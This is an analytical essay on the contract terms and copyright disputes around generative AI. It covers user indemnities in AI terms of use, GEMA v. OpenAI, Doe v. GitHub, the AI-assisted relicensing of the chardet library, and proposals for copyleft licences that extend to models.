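The products dropped from the study include IBM Watson and the cloud AI services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which mainly serve businesses. The figures therefore describe the terms ordinary users accept, not terms across the whole market. The figures also give a little-used product the same weight as ChatGPT.

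### Rights over inputs and outputs

A provider needs some permission to copy what a user uploads, because its servers have to copy a picture to edit it. Most of the 73 licences went much further. Only five limited the provider to serving the user who submitted the material. Another 35 let the provider use the material to serve other users, 22 allowed any business purpose, and ten had no limit. Just over half of the 73 licences were irrevocable.

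Newman and Sawicki imagine a photographer who uploads her studio portrait of a famous musician to Midjourney and asks for changes. On their reading of Midjourney's licence, the company could display the original portrait on its front page or sell prints of it without paying her. They note that social media companies have relied on similar clauses to exploit users' photos.

The terms on outputs are more favourable to users. Two thirds of the products leave any copyright with the user, though some do so only for paying customers. The image generator Leonardo keeps the rights in free users' outputs but gives paying users the rights in theirs. Suno, which generates music, gives paying users ownership and free users only a licence. Ownership may be worth little in the United States, where an unedited output probably has no copyright. Where the user does have copyright, for example because the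 output preserves their own drawing, most providers take a licence over it, so the user can't promise a client exclusive rights.

### "Copyright crumple zones"

Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision. Newman and Sawicki adapt the phrase to argue that the terms of use for AI tools turn users into "copyright crumple zones", who absorb the impact of conflicts between AI companies and copyright owners.

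The terms shift risk to users through warranties and indemnities. Most products require users to give warranties, which are binding assurances. Many of these concern material the user uploads, which the user can usually check. But 36 products require users to promise that their use of the service won't infringe anyone's rights. Nobody can be sure of keeping that promise, because the model generates the words or pixels, and someone can infringe copyright without intending to or knowing it. In 75 products, the user must also indemnify the provider. Breaking the terms triggers this duty in 64 of them, and simply using the service triggers it in 60.

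American courts have not settled whether the user or the provider is responsible for an infringing output. Under a test from the early internet, a shop copies a book if its staff make the copy, but not if it only lets customers use its photocopier. An AI service fits neither description well. Newman and Sawicki argue that the answer may make no difference to the user, because a provider that is held liable can recover the money from the user under its terms of use.

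US law allows statutory damages of up to $30,000 per work even when the infringement was not wilful, so ten pictures that each infringe a different work could cost $300,000. The usual minimum is $750 per work, though a court can reduce it to $200 if the infringer had no reason to suspect infringement. The owner can claim statutory damages only if the work was registered in time.

A provider that sued its own customers would lose business, and none appears to have tried. Newman and Sawicki reply that the record industry sued individual file sharers, one of whom faced a verdict of $1.92 million over 24 songs, but the record companies weren't suing their own subscribers. Newman and Sawicki's other example is more convincing. If copyright suits bankrupted a provider, its trustee would have to collect money for the creditors and wouldn't need to worry about losing customers.

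The count also overstates how many people some of the clauses cover. OpenAI's general terms of December 2024 required only businesses and organisations to indemnify the company. American courts also tend to read an indemnity narrowly when it would make one party pay for the other's own fault, so an ordinary user faces a small risk of a very large loss.

### When the user is the one harmed

The terms are much less favourable to a user who has a claim against the provider. Newman and Sawicki describe a user bound only by the kinds of terms that more than half of the products use. That user must arbitrate in the provider's home jurisdiction, under the law the provider chose, and has given up any claim for negligence. If they won, they would probably receive no more than $100. Fixed caps on damages ranged from $50 to $500. Another 24 products limited damages to what the user had paid, so someone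 on a free plan could recover nothing.

The terms of 58 products also cancel any promises made outside them. A company may advertise that it will defend its customers against copyright claims, but a user whose contract omits that promise would struggle to rely on the advertisement.

Arbitration clauses were less common than in an earlier study of online contracts in other industries, at 55% compared with 66%. Of the 47 products with an arbitration clause, 28 let disputes over intellectual property go to court.

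Providers can change almost all the terms without the user's agreement, and the terms of 47 products allow this without meaningful notice. Some providers only update the date at the top of a web page that hardly anyone opens. Most American courts enforce clauses that allow such changes if the provider gives at least minimal notice. But Newman and Sawicki cite a 2025 decision by the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which held that a power to rewrite the terms at will made an arbitration agreement non-binding.

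### Indemnities for business customers

Only Adobe Firefly, an image generator, and a small tool called SummarizeBot promised to indemnify the users in Newman and Sawicki's sample over infringing outputs. Business customers have had such promises since 2023, when the main providers introduced them within a few months of each other:

| Provider | Introduced | Who is covered | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
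| Microsoft | September 2023 | Commercial customers of its Copilot assistants, and later developers using OpenAI models on its Azure cloud | Keep the built-in filters on. Azure customers must also add listed safeguards |
| Google | October 2023 | Business customers of named services | Don't disable filters or ignore source citations, and stop using an output after a complaint |
| OpenAI | November 2023 | Enterprise customers and developers who connect their own software to its models | Use the filters and citations provided, and don't modify the output |
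| Anthropic | December 2023 | Commercial customers, for paid use | No cover for claims that arise from the customer's changes or additions |

A business that receives a claim has to notify the provider promptly and let it run the defence. The provider then pays the lawyers and any judgment or agreed settlement. None of the four companies covers a customer who knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to infringe, or who supplied material it had no right to use. They also exclude trademark claims over the use of an output in business, so the indemnity offers little protection for a generated logo.

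Businesses are advised to edit AI outputs enough to own copyright in the result, but a company that does so may lose OpenAI's protection against being sued over it, because that protection excludes outputs the customer has modified or combined with other products. Anthropic's exclusion is narrower, because it applies only to the extent that the change caused the claim.

These promises are good evidence that contract terms can lower a user's risk before courts rule. In 2023 nobody knew which outputs would infringe, but a company could still buy protection against infringement claims. The providers acted because business customers were worried about being sued and had lawyers who would read the contract. These customers are the informed minority that Bakos and colleagues could not find among retail shoppers. Most customers who benefit never negotiated, because the promise is part of the standard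 business terms and a small firm gets it by choosing the right plan.

A provider that indemnifies its users also has a reason to prevent infringement by building better filters, an incentive that weakens when users indemnify the provider. Either indemnity is worth only what the party giving it can pay, so one from Microsoft is much more valuable than one from a start-up.

### One image on two plans

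Suppose the payroll company needs a picture for its website. An employee asks an image generator for a cheerful paper alarm clock and publishes the result, which closely resembles an illustrator's registered drawing. The illustrator sues and wins $20,000, and the defence costs $100,000.

The company might have signed up for a consumer plan that includes a typical warranty, requires the company to indemnify the provider and caps the provider's liability at $100. Or it might have bought a business plan under which the provider indemnifies its customers.

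| Who the illustrator sues | Consumer plan | Business plan |
|---|---|---|
| The payroll company | The company pays $120,000 and can recover at most $100 | The provider pays $120,000 |
| The provider | The provider pays $120,000 and can claim it from the company | The provider pays $120,000 |

The company's position depends on the plan, not on whom the court holds responsible. The business plan protects the company only if it and its employee were careful. The provider could refuse to pay if the employee uploaded the illustrator's drawing and asked for something similar, or if the company left the picture online after a complaint. If the employee had used a personal account, the company would have no contract with the provider, and the employee might personally have promised to cover the provider's losses.

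### *GEMA v. OpenAI*

The Munich song-lyrics case concerned whom a copyright owner can hold responsible, which a contract between provider and user can't settle. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, brought the case. Its lawyers switched off web search, so the text had to come from the model, and asked ChatGPT for the words of nine well-known German songs with prompts such as "What are the lyrics of [title]". ChatGPT reproduced large parts of some songs and shorter passages of others, mixed with invented lines.

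OpenAI argued that only the user made the copies, since the prompt started the process and determined the output. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, OpenAI held that users produce the chatbot's output and are responsible for it. OpenAI also accused GEMA of provoking the results by testing prompts repeatedly and setting up customised versions of ChatGPT as experts in song lyrics.

The court rejected these arguments on 11 November 2025. In LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the judges reasoned that OpenAI controlled the copying because it had chosen the training data, trained the models and designed their architecture, while the simple prompts did not dictate the content. The court distinguished ChatGPT from an online recorder for radio programmes, where the user counts as the maker of the recording. It accepted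 that control might pass to a user who provoked an infringing output, but found that nobody had done so here.

Under this approach, even a very short passage can infringe. The court protected 15 words from Herbert Grönemeyer's song "Männer", even though the rest of the output contained invented lines. It ordered OpenAI to stop and held the company liable for damages, with the amount to be decided later.

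OpenAI appealed, and the case tracker *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court. The Regional Court has since ruled against Suno. Rath (2026), in *Klage der Gema*, reported in July that Suno must pay damages. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) explains that the court again found infringement in both the outputs and the model.

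Neither decision protects users from liability. No user was a party to the OpenAI case, and posting generated lyrics on a website is a separate act. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, GEMA also wants licence fees for what users do with outputs, such as publishing them. The court did not base OpenAI's liability on OpenAI's terms of use, so its decision leaves open whether a provider could recover its losses from a user under an indemnity.

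OpenAI's argument fits a pattern in the industry's early terms. *Private Ordering and Generative AI* (Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues, 2024) reports the early-2023 study of 13 providers, which found that nearly all of them assigned outputs to users. The paper concludes that providers were presenting themselves as neutral intermediaries, like search engines or social networks, although their systems generate content rather than just host what other people post. A provider that assigns the output to the user can also argue that the user should be responsible for it. The study was a small pilot and most of the terms have changed since, but the Munich court considered much the same comparison and refused to treat OpenAI like a hosting platform.

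### Unfair terms in Europe

European consumers have a defence that most American users lack. Under a 1993 EU directive, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. Judges must consider whether a term is unfair even if the consumer doesn't raise the issue, and they can't narrow an unfair term to make it enforceable. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 contains a similar test.

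A broad indemnity for AI outputs would probably fail. The consumer can neither foresee nor prevent an accidental infringement, while the provider can filter outputs and spread the cost across all its customers. German courts have generally been hostile to standard terms that make a customer liable without fault. No European court appears to have ruled on an AI provider's indemnity yet.

Other common terms are vulnerable. The directive's list of suspect terms includes terms that let a business change the contract without a valid reason stated in it, or that force consumers into arbitration. European research that Newman and Sawicki cite adds terms that impose distant courts and foreign law. Consumer groups can challenge such terms before anyone has suffered a loss. In 2018, a Paris court struck out more than 250 clauses in Twitter's terms at the request of the group UFC-Que Choisir.

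The directive protects only people acting outside their trade or profession. It covers a student who generates a birthday card, but not a freelance designer who uses the same kind of account for a client. It also does not cover the payroll company, even though it is on a consumer plan. National law may still help the designer. German courts, for example, also review standard terms between businesses, though less strictly.

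### Whether such terms are a social contract

An obvious objection to calling AI terms of use a social contract is that the provider writes them and can change them at any time, while the user has probably never read them. Newman and Sawicki call these terms "efforts to dictate by fiat in fine print" who controls what AI creates. They want courts and legislatures to decide that in public.

They also worry that the terms will prevent courts from ever ruling. Arbitration is often private and leaves no judgment for later courts to follow or for legislators to correct. If so, terms meant to govern AI tools while the law is unsettled could help keep it unsettled. This is less of a problem for copyright than for negligence or privacy. GEMA never accepted OpenAI's terms, so no arbitration clause could have kept it out of court. But a person harmed by a chatbot's bad advice is usually its user and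 has accepted the clause.

One-sided drafting does little harm when the drafter only gives something up permanently, but most of these terms let the provider take back what it gave. Newman and Sawicki would not be surprised if some providers claimed more rights in outputs once those outputs became valuable.

Providers can reply that users choose what to ask for and what to publish, and that no company can check millions of outputs against every existing work. Someone who uploads a film still and asks for a copy should bear the consequences. A free service also can't afford to insure every user, and its terms have to change as the product and the law do.

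Much of this is reasonable, but it supports a narrower indemnity than most providers use. In their business contracts, the largest companies already distinguish between customers who infringe by accident and those who infringe knowingly or switch off the filters. The Munich court similarly treated provoked outputs separately. A consumer term that made users pay only for infringement they intended or provoked would meet the providers' main complaint. The cost of insurance is a good reason not to indemnify free users, but it doesn't justify making them indemnify the provider.

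### Voiding terms and penalising them

Newman and Sawicki doubt that clearer notices would help. They cite an experiment in which disclosing unenforceable terms made people more likely to believe the terms were binding. They recommend that legislators void one-sided terms, including the broad indemnities, preferably by federal statute. Providers would then have to bear the risk themselves, which would give them a reason to seek a compromise with copyright owners, as internet companies did before Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in 1998.

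Voiding one kind of term may achieve little if providers can rely on others. A Senate bill introduced in July 2025 by Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley would create a right to sue over misuse of data and void arbitration clauses and class-action waivers for those claims. A provider could comply with the bill and still use its terms to cap damages at $50.

Void terms still deter people, so Newman and Sawicki would also consider fines or a presumption of liability, especially in combination, for companies that keep using them. California has refused to enforce non-compete clauses since 1872, but employers there kept putting them in contracts.

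The case for voiding the broad indemnities is strong, because providers that would never enforce them against ordinary users would lose almost nothing. Penalties for combining terms are harder to design, because Newman and Sawicki don't specify which combinations should count, and a cap on damages may be fair for a free tool. The EU offers a more workable model. Since 2022 its member states have had to provide penalties for unfair terms, but they may limit these to terms that national law always treats as unfair and to businesses that keep using a term after a final ruling against it.

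## Open-source licences and the code that AI tools write

The songwriters in the Munich case had no contract with OpenAI or its users, so they could rely only on copyright. Open-source programmers whose code appears in an AI tool's output are in a similar position, except that they published licence terms with their code. Neither the tool's vendor nor its customer can waive those terms, and the customer may not know they exist.

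### What the conditions require

An attribution condition requires anyone who passes on the code to keep the author's copyright notice and the licence text with it. In the MIT licence, this applies to "all copies or substantial portions of the Software". Copyleft conditions go further, and *Legal Aspects for Software Developers Interested in Generative AI Applications* (2024) distinguishes weak copyleft, under which people must share their changes to the licensed code, from strong copyleft, which typically covers the complete derived work. The GPL is a strong copyleft licence. The GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL), a related licence for libraries, is a weak one, so a proprietary program may use an LGPL library as long as the library itself stays under the LGPL.

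Suppose the payroll company's time-zone function turns out to be a near copy of someone else's. If the original has the MIT licence, the company can comply by adding a notice. If it has the GPL, complying would mean offering customers the source code of the whole program under the GPL. The company would more likely replace the function and perhaps pay the copyright holder for the copies it had already sold.

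Neither condition applies to an output that copies only what the code does. If a model has learned from a GPL project how time zones work and writes its own version, the GPL no more applies to that version than to the work of a programmer who once read the project's code.

Close copies seem to be uncommon. *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) compared functions written by ChatGPT with existing copyleft code and found potential violations in at most 3.35% of cases, though even 3% of a large program is many functions. Similar outputs were more common when the prompt gave the model more context than a function's signature and description. The study used models that are now old, and similarity doesn't prove infringement, since many short functions have one obvious form.

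### *Doe v. GitHub*

The main American lawsuit over these conditions began in November 2022. Anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over the coding tools Copilot and Codex, which had been trained on public projects on GitHub. The programmers alleged that the tools sometimes reproduced their code without the notices its licences required.

The claimants relied mainly on section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids people to remove copyright management information, such as an author's name or licence terms. They did not bring an ordinary claim of copyright infringement. Section 1202 appeals to claimants because it provides for damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, and most courts don't require them to have registered the copyright first.

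| Claim or remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Removing copyright information (DMCA) | The trial judge dismissed it in June 2024, and the appeals court agreed in September 2026 |
| Breach of the open-source licences, by all defendants | Still before the trial court |
| Breach of contract by selling licensed material, by GitHub | Still before the trial court |
| Interference with business, negligence and unfair competition | Dismissed |
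| The defendants' profits, and punitive damages | Dismissed |

Judge Jon Tigar explained the 2024 rulings in the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2024). He read the DMCA as requiring an identical copy, which the programmers had not shown. They argued that GitHub would not have built a filter that can block suggestions matching public code unless Copilot copied. Tigar did not think the filter's existence made copying of their own code any more likely. They also cited research on how models memorise training data, but it had found that Copilot rarely reproduced memorised code unless a user supplied long excerpts very similar to the original.

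Tigar let the licence claim go ahead. OpenAI had argued that attribution terms are conditions, so breaking them is copyright infringement and not breach of contract. *Jacobsen v. Katzer* had used the same reasoning in favour of an open-source programmer. Tigar agreed that the terms were probably conditions, but held that a copyright owner may choose which of the two claims to bring. He also ruled that the programmers could not recover the defendants' profits for breach of contract. Since they gave their code away, as Jacobsen did, they may receive little money even if they win.

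Tigar allowed an early appeal on the DMCA claim, and the Ninth Circuit decided it on 16 September 2026. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (Miller, 2026), the court accepted that the programmers faced a substantial risk of injury, but held that Copilot does not remove notices, because it writes new code that never contained them. According to CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), the court added that close similarity can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice. CCIA, a trade association, had filed a brief supporting the defendants.

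The programmers had also suggested that the companies removed notices when preparing the training data. The court refused to consider this because the programmers had not properly raised it: their complaint "is not about training. It just isn't." Other programmers could still bring that claim.

In *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026), Duane O'Brien, who runs the Open Source Initiative, points out that the court didn't decide whether the companies had honoured the licences. He thinks anyone who builds on open-source code should honour its licence. That is a fair statement of what programmers expect, but it is too broad as a statement of law, because the programmers still have to show that the tools' outputs copy or derive from their code. After almost four years, no court has ruled on whether any output did.

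### Five days with Claude Code

The dispute over chardet concerned a whole library that a maintainer deliberately rewrote. Chardet is a widely used Python module that detects the character encoding of text. Mark Pilgrim ported it from Mozilla code and published it in 2006 under the LGPL. In 2011 he took his websites offline and left the internet, and Dan Blanchard became the maintainer the following year.

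The licence kept chardet out of Python's standard library, the modules that come with every copy of Python. In *The relicensing of chardet*, Corbet (2026) quotes Blanchard complaining in 2021 that he wanted to change the licence but could not because of the code chardet was based on.

In 2026 Blanchard had the code written again. Techdirt's *Can Agentic AI Coding Tools Finally End Copyright For Software* describes his method. He set out the architecture in a design document, gave Anthropic's Claude Code a list of requirements, and started in an empty repository without the old source code. He told Claude not to base anything on code under the LGPL or GPL. He says he wrote none of the code by hand but reviewed and tested every piece. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that the work took about five days.

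He released the result on 2 March as chardet 7.0.0, under the MIT licence, with the same name and programming interface as before. According to release notes quoted in the comments under Corbet's article, it was 30 times faster than version 6 and raised accuracy on the project's tests from 88.2% to 98.1%.

Two days later Pilgrim reappeared and filed a GitHub complaint titled "No right to relicense this project". He argued that modified LGPL code must stay under the LGPL, and that calling the new version a complete rewrite made no difference because the maintainers knew the old code well. In his view, using "a fancy code generator" gave them no extra rights.

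Pilgrim was contrasting the rewrite with a clean-room one. In a clean-room rewrite, one team writes a specification, and a second team that has never seen the original code writes the new program from that specification. Blanchard answered that a clean room is only a means of producing independent code and that he had produced it another way. As evidence, he used the plagiarism-detection tool JPlag, which measured less than 1.3% structural similarity between version 7 and any earlier release.

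On 24 March Blanchard changed the licence again. chardet's *Changelog* (2026) records a move to 0BSD, which doesn't even require attribution, for every release since 7.0.0. This was the opposite of what Pilgrim had asked for, and nobody appears to have sued.

### Whether version 7 derives from the old code

Under American law, Pilgrim would have to show that version 7 contains protected expression from the old code. Blanchard's decade of work on chardet would make copying easier to prove, but knowing the old code doesn't infringe its copyright. The law also doesn't require a clean room, which is mainly a way to collect evidence that nobody copied.

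The JPlag score is good evidence against direct copying, but version 7 could still be derived from the earlier code. Corbet notes that a language model can easily rewrite code in a style that similarity checkers won't recognise. A translation of chardet into the programming language Lisp would also score low, but most people would still call it derived. However, a translation would not normally run 30 times faster, which suggests that version 7 has a substantially different design.

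Blanchard's separation from the old code was also incomplete. Corbet reports that Claude looked at LGPL source code at one point, while Taylor Wessing's account of the objection mentions only metadata from the old version. Claude's training data almost certainly included earlier releases too. The Free Software Foundation argued that there is nothing "clean" about a model that has already taken in the code it has to reimplement. This is a good reason not to call the process a clean room. But if exposure in training were enough to make an output a derived work, almost everything Claude writes would derive from millions of projects, and American courts have so far looked for similarity in the output itself.

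Richard Fontana, who helped write version 3 of the LGPL, saw no basis for requiring version 7 of chardet to use the LGPL. In a comment reproduced on Simon Willison's blog (2026), he noted that nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified protected material that survived from the earlier versions. The open-source lawyer Heather Meeker, in *The Chardet Controversy*, thinks he is probably right. On the evidence so far, Blanchard has the better legal case in the United States, though someone could still find a copied passage.

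Claude wrote the new code, so Blanchard may own no copyright in it. By choosing 0BSD, he gave up an attribution condition that he might not have been able to enforce. Meeker notes that this does not affect Pilgrim's complaint.

The payroll company may be affected if its program uses chardet to read uploaded staff lists and updates its components automatically, because the program could have moved from version 6 to version 7 without anyone noticing the new licence. If a court later held that version 7 derives from the old code, Blanchard's permission would not cover Pilgrim's rights. The company could protect itself with little effort by continuing to treat chardet as an LGPL library, as it had been doing.

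### The complaint about the name

Many critics would have objected even if a court had cleared version 7. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* argues that chardet's value lies in the trust its name has built up, and that independent code should have an independent name. Thousands of projects list chardet as a component, and Blanchard's code reached them as an ordinary update. Corbet also thinks a new module called something like "detectchar" would have caused much less controversy.

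Blanchard told users that version 7 was the next release of chardet and told Pilgrim that it was a separate work. The two claims are legally compatible, but together they gave him the benefits of continuing the project without keeping its licence. People who had contributed to chardet could reasonably have expected later versions to stay under copyleft.

In Blanchard's defence, he had maintained the library for more than ten years, and its author had been absent even longer. Meeker suggests that chardet's reputation by 2026 was as much Blanchard's doing as anyone's, so he perhaps controls the name. She also considers the rewrite one of the more conscientious she has seen, because he published his plans and notes. More broadly, she worries that copyright lasts far too long for software and lets authors who have left a project, or their heirs, obstruct the people who maintain it. Users also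 got a faster library with fewer licence conditions.

ShiftMag counted 242 comments in response. Some commenters compared Blanchard to a sex offender or offered to pay for lawsuits.

### Extending copyleft to models

One response is to write a stronger licence, such as the Contextual Copyleft AI licence that Shanklin, Hine and colleagues (2026) propose in *The case for contextual copyleft*. It extends a programmer's conditions on code to generative models trained on that code. Ordinary copyleft applies when someone distributes a modified program, whereas under the new licence, training a model would bring a similar duty to share the model. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this would give developers more control and encourage open-source AI. It should also make it harder for companies to call a model open while keeping important parts closed.

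A licence condition on AI training would work only if the company training the model needs permission to use the code. In the United States, that depends on fair use. If training is fair use, as one federal judge decided about books in the case against Anthropic, the company can ignore the licence, however clearly it covers AI. If training is not fair use, as the Third Circuit held about Ross's legal search engine, the condition matters. A contract could in theory bind the company anyway, but anyone can usually get public code without clicking to accept terms.

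EU law gives programmers a clearer way to apply their licence terms to AI training. A 2019 directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, which is generally thought to include AI training, unless the owner has expressly reserved that right. For material online, the reservation should be machine-readable. Owners can't opt out of a separate exception for research organisations, but that exception doesn't cover copyright in computer programs. A programmer who makes a valid reservation can therefore require even a university to get permission, and can offer it on copyleft terms. A paragraph in a licence file may not count as a valid reservation, so a careful programmer would add a signal that crawlers can read.

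Enforcement would be difficult even where the licence applied. The programmer would first have to find out that a company had trained on the code. A court would then be more likely to award damages or forbid further use than to order the company to publish its weights. Strong copyleft licences can also conflict. *Legal Aspects for Software Developers Interested in Generative AI Applications* points out that a developer might have to share data that another licence forbids them to share. A company that trains on millions of projects would probably leave out any code under the new licence. That would suit programmers who want to keep their work out of AI, but it would not produce more open models.

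Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that open-source AI is easier to misuse and think the licence needs regulation alongside it. A duty to share models also wouldn't have kept chardet under the LGPL, since an open model can rewrite a library as easily as a closed one.

### The Software Freedom Conservancy's recommendations

The Software Freedom Conservancy, an American non-profit that supports free software projects and enforces copyleft licences, has tried to influence contributors directly. Its *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions* contains fourteen points, none compulsory. The first is that the community should support people who refuse to use AI, and another is that projects that ban AI code should be kind when turning away people who submit it.

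To make it easier to trace where code came from, contributors should disclose which AI system and version they used and how it helped, in a form that software can read. They should also archive their prompts and notes as if these were part of the source code. If a passage was copied, these records could help show how it happened. The Conservancy calls disclosure "a moral imperative", but a contributor who wants to hide a tool's involvement can choose not to disclose it.

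The Conservancy warns against assuming that AI tools have already destroyed copyleft. It distinguishes what a model learned in training, which courts have yet to address, from what a user gives it during a session. A programmer who gives a tool the code of a copyleft project and asks for a patch must release the patch under the project's licence. Blanchard used an empty repository to avoid that situation.

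For everything else, the Conservancy recommends "Copyleft Everything". The popular models have all learned from copyleft code, so releasing their output under a copyleft licence is less likely to break a condition than releasing it under MIT. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't remove the risk, because the original author's notice would still be missing and some copyleft licences are incompatible with each other. If the output has no copyright, the new licence also can't force anyone else to share their changes.

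Blanchard met many of these standards. He disclosed his use of Claude, kept his planning documents and reviewed the code, but the dispute arose anyway because critics objected to the change of licence. Bradley Kuhn, who helped draft GCC's exception, is leading the Conservancy's study of the case. He warned in a post as bkuhn that the work would take a long time, and advised anyone using chardet commercially to call their lawyer in the meantime.

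### Enforcement when a rewrite takes days

Copyleft has always depended more on incentives than on lawsuits. Most companies that wanted a GPL library found it easier to comply than to write their own, and those that broke the licence risked public criticism. The GNU Project itself began in 1983 as a rewrite of the proprietary system Unix, and the work took many skilled programmers years. Techdirt argues that AI has cut the cost of such work by orders of magnitude. The five-day rewrite of chardet supports this, at least for a small library with a good set of tests.

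Criticism alone did not protect chardet's licence. The ranchers Ellickson studied could punish a bad neighbour because they would need each other's help later. Blanchard controlled the project and its releases, so his critics had little to withhold from him. A company that rewrites a library for its own closed product has even less to fear, because nobody outside may ever see the code, and a scanner that looks for copied passages won't find any.

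Meeker thinks rewriting a library just to escape copyleft will still not be worthwhile. Whoever rewrites it has to maintain the new version alone, which usually costs more than complying with the licence, and persuade others to trust it. AI can reduce the cost of maintenance too, but trust takes longer to build. Blanchard avoided having to build it by keeping the library's name. A project that wants to discourage rewrites might therefore benefit from having a foundation control its name and release account, so that anyone who replaces the code under a different licence has to earn users' trust without them.

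AI tools make software easier to rewrite, so free software developers can also use them to replace proprietary programs. This makes copyleft less necessary as well as weaker. But the tools still sometimes reproduce code closely, and companies still avoid legal uncertainty, so Techdirt goes too far in concluding that AI makes copyright irrelevant for software.

Some projects have tightened their terms in response. Asahi Linux, which makes Linux run on Apple's newer computers, had put most of its code under the MIT licence so that anyone could reuse it, including developers of the BSD operating systems. Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) reports that the project moved to the GPL in November after finding what it considered licence laundering with AI. The GPL gives Asahi a stronger claim than the MIT licence did against someone whose tool copies its code, but not against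 someone whose tool rewrites the code without copying any of it. The change also means that BSD developers, who did nothing wrong, can no longer use new Asahi code on the old terms.
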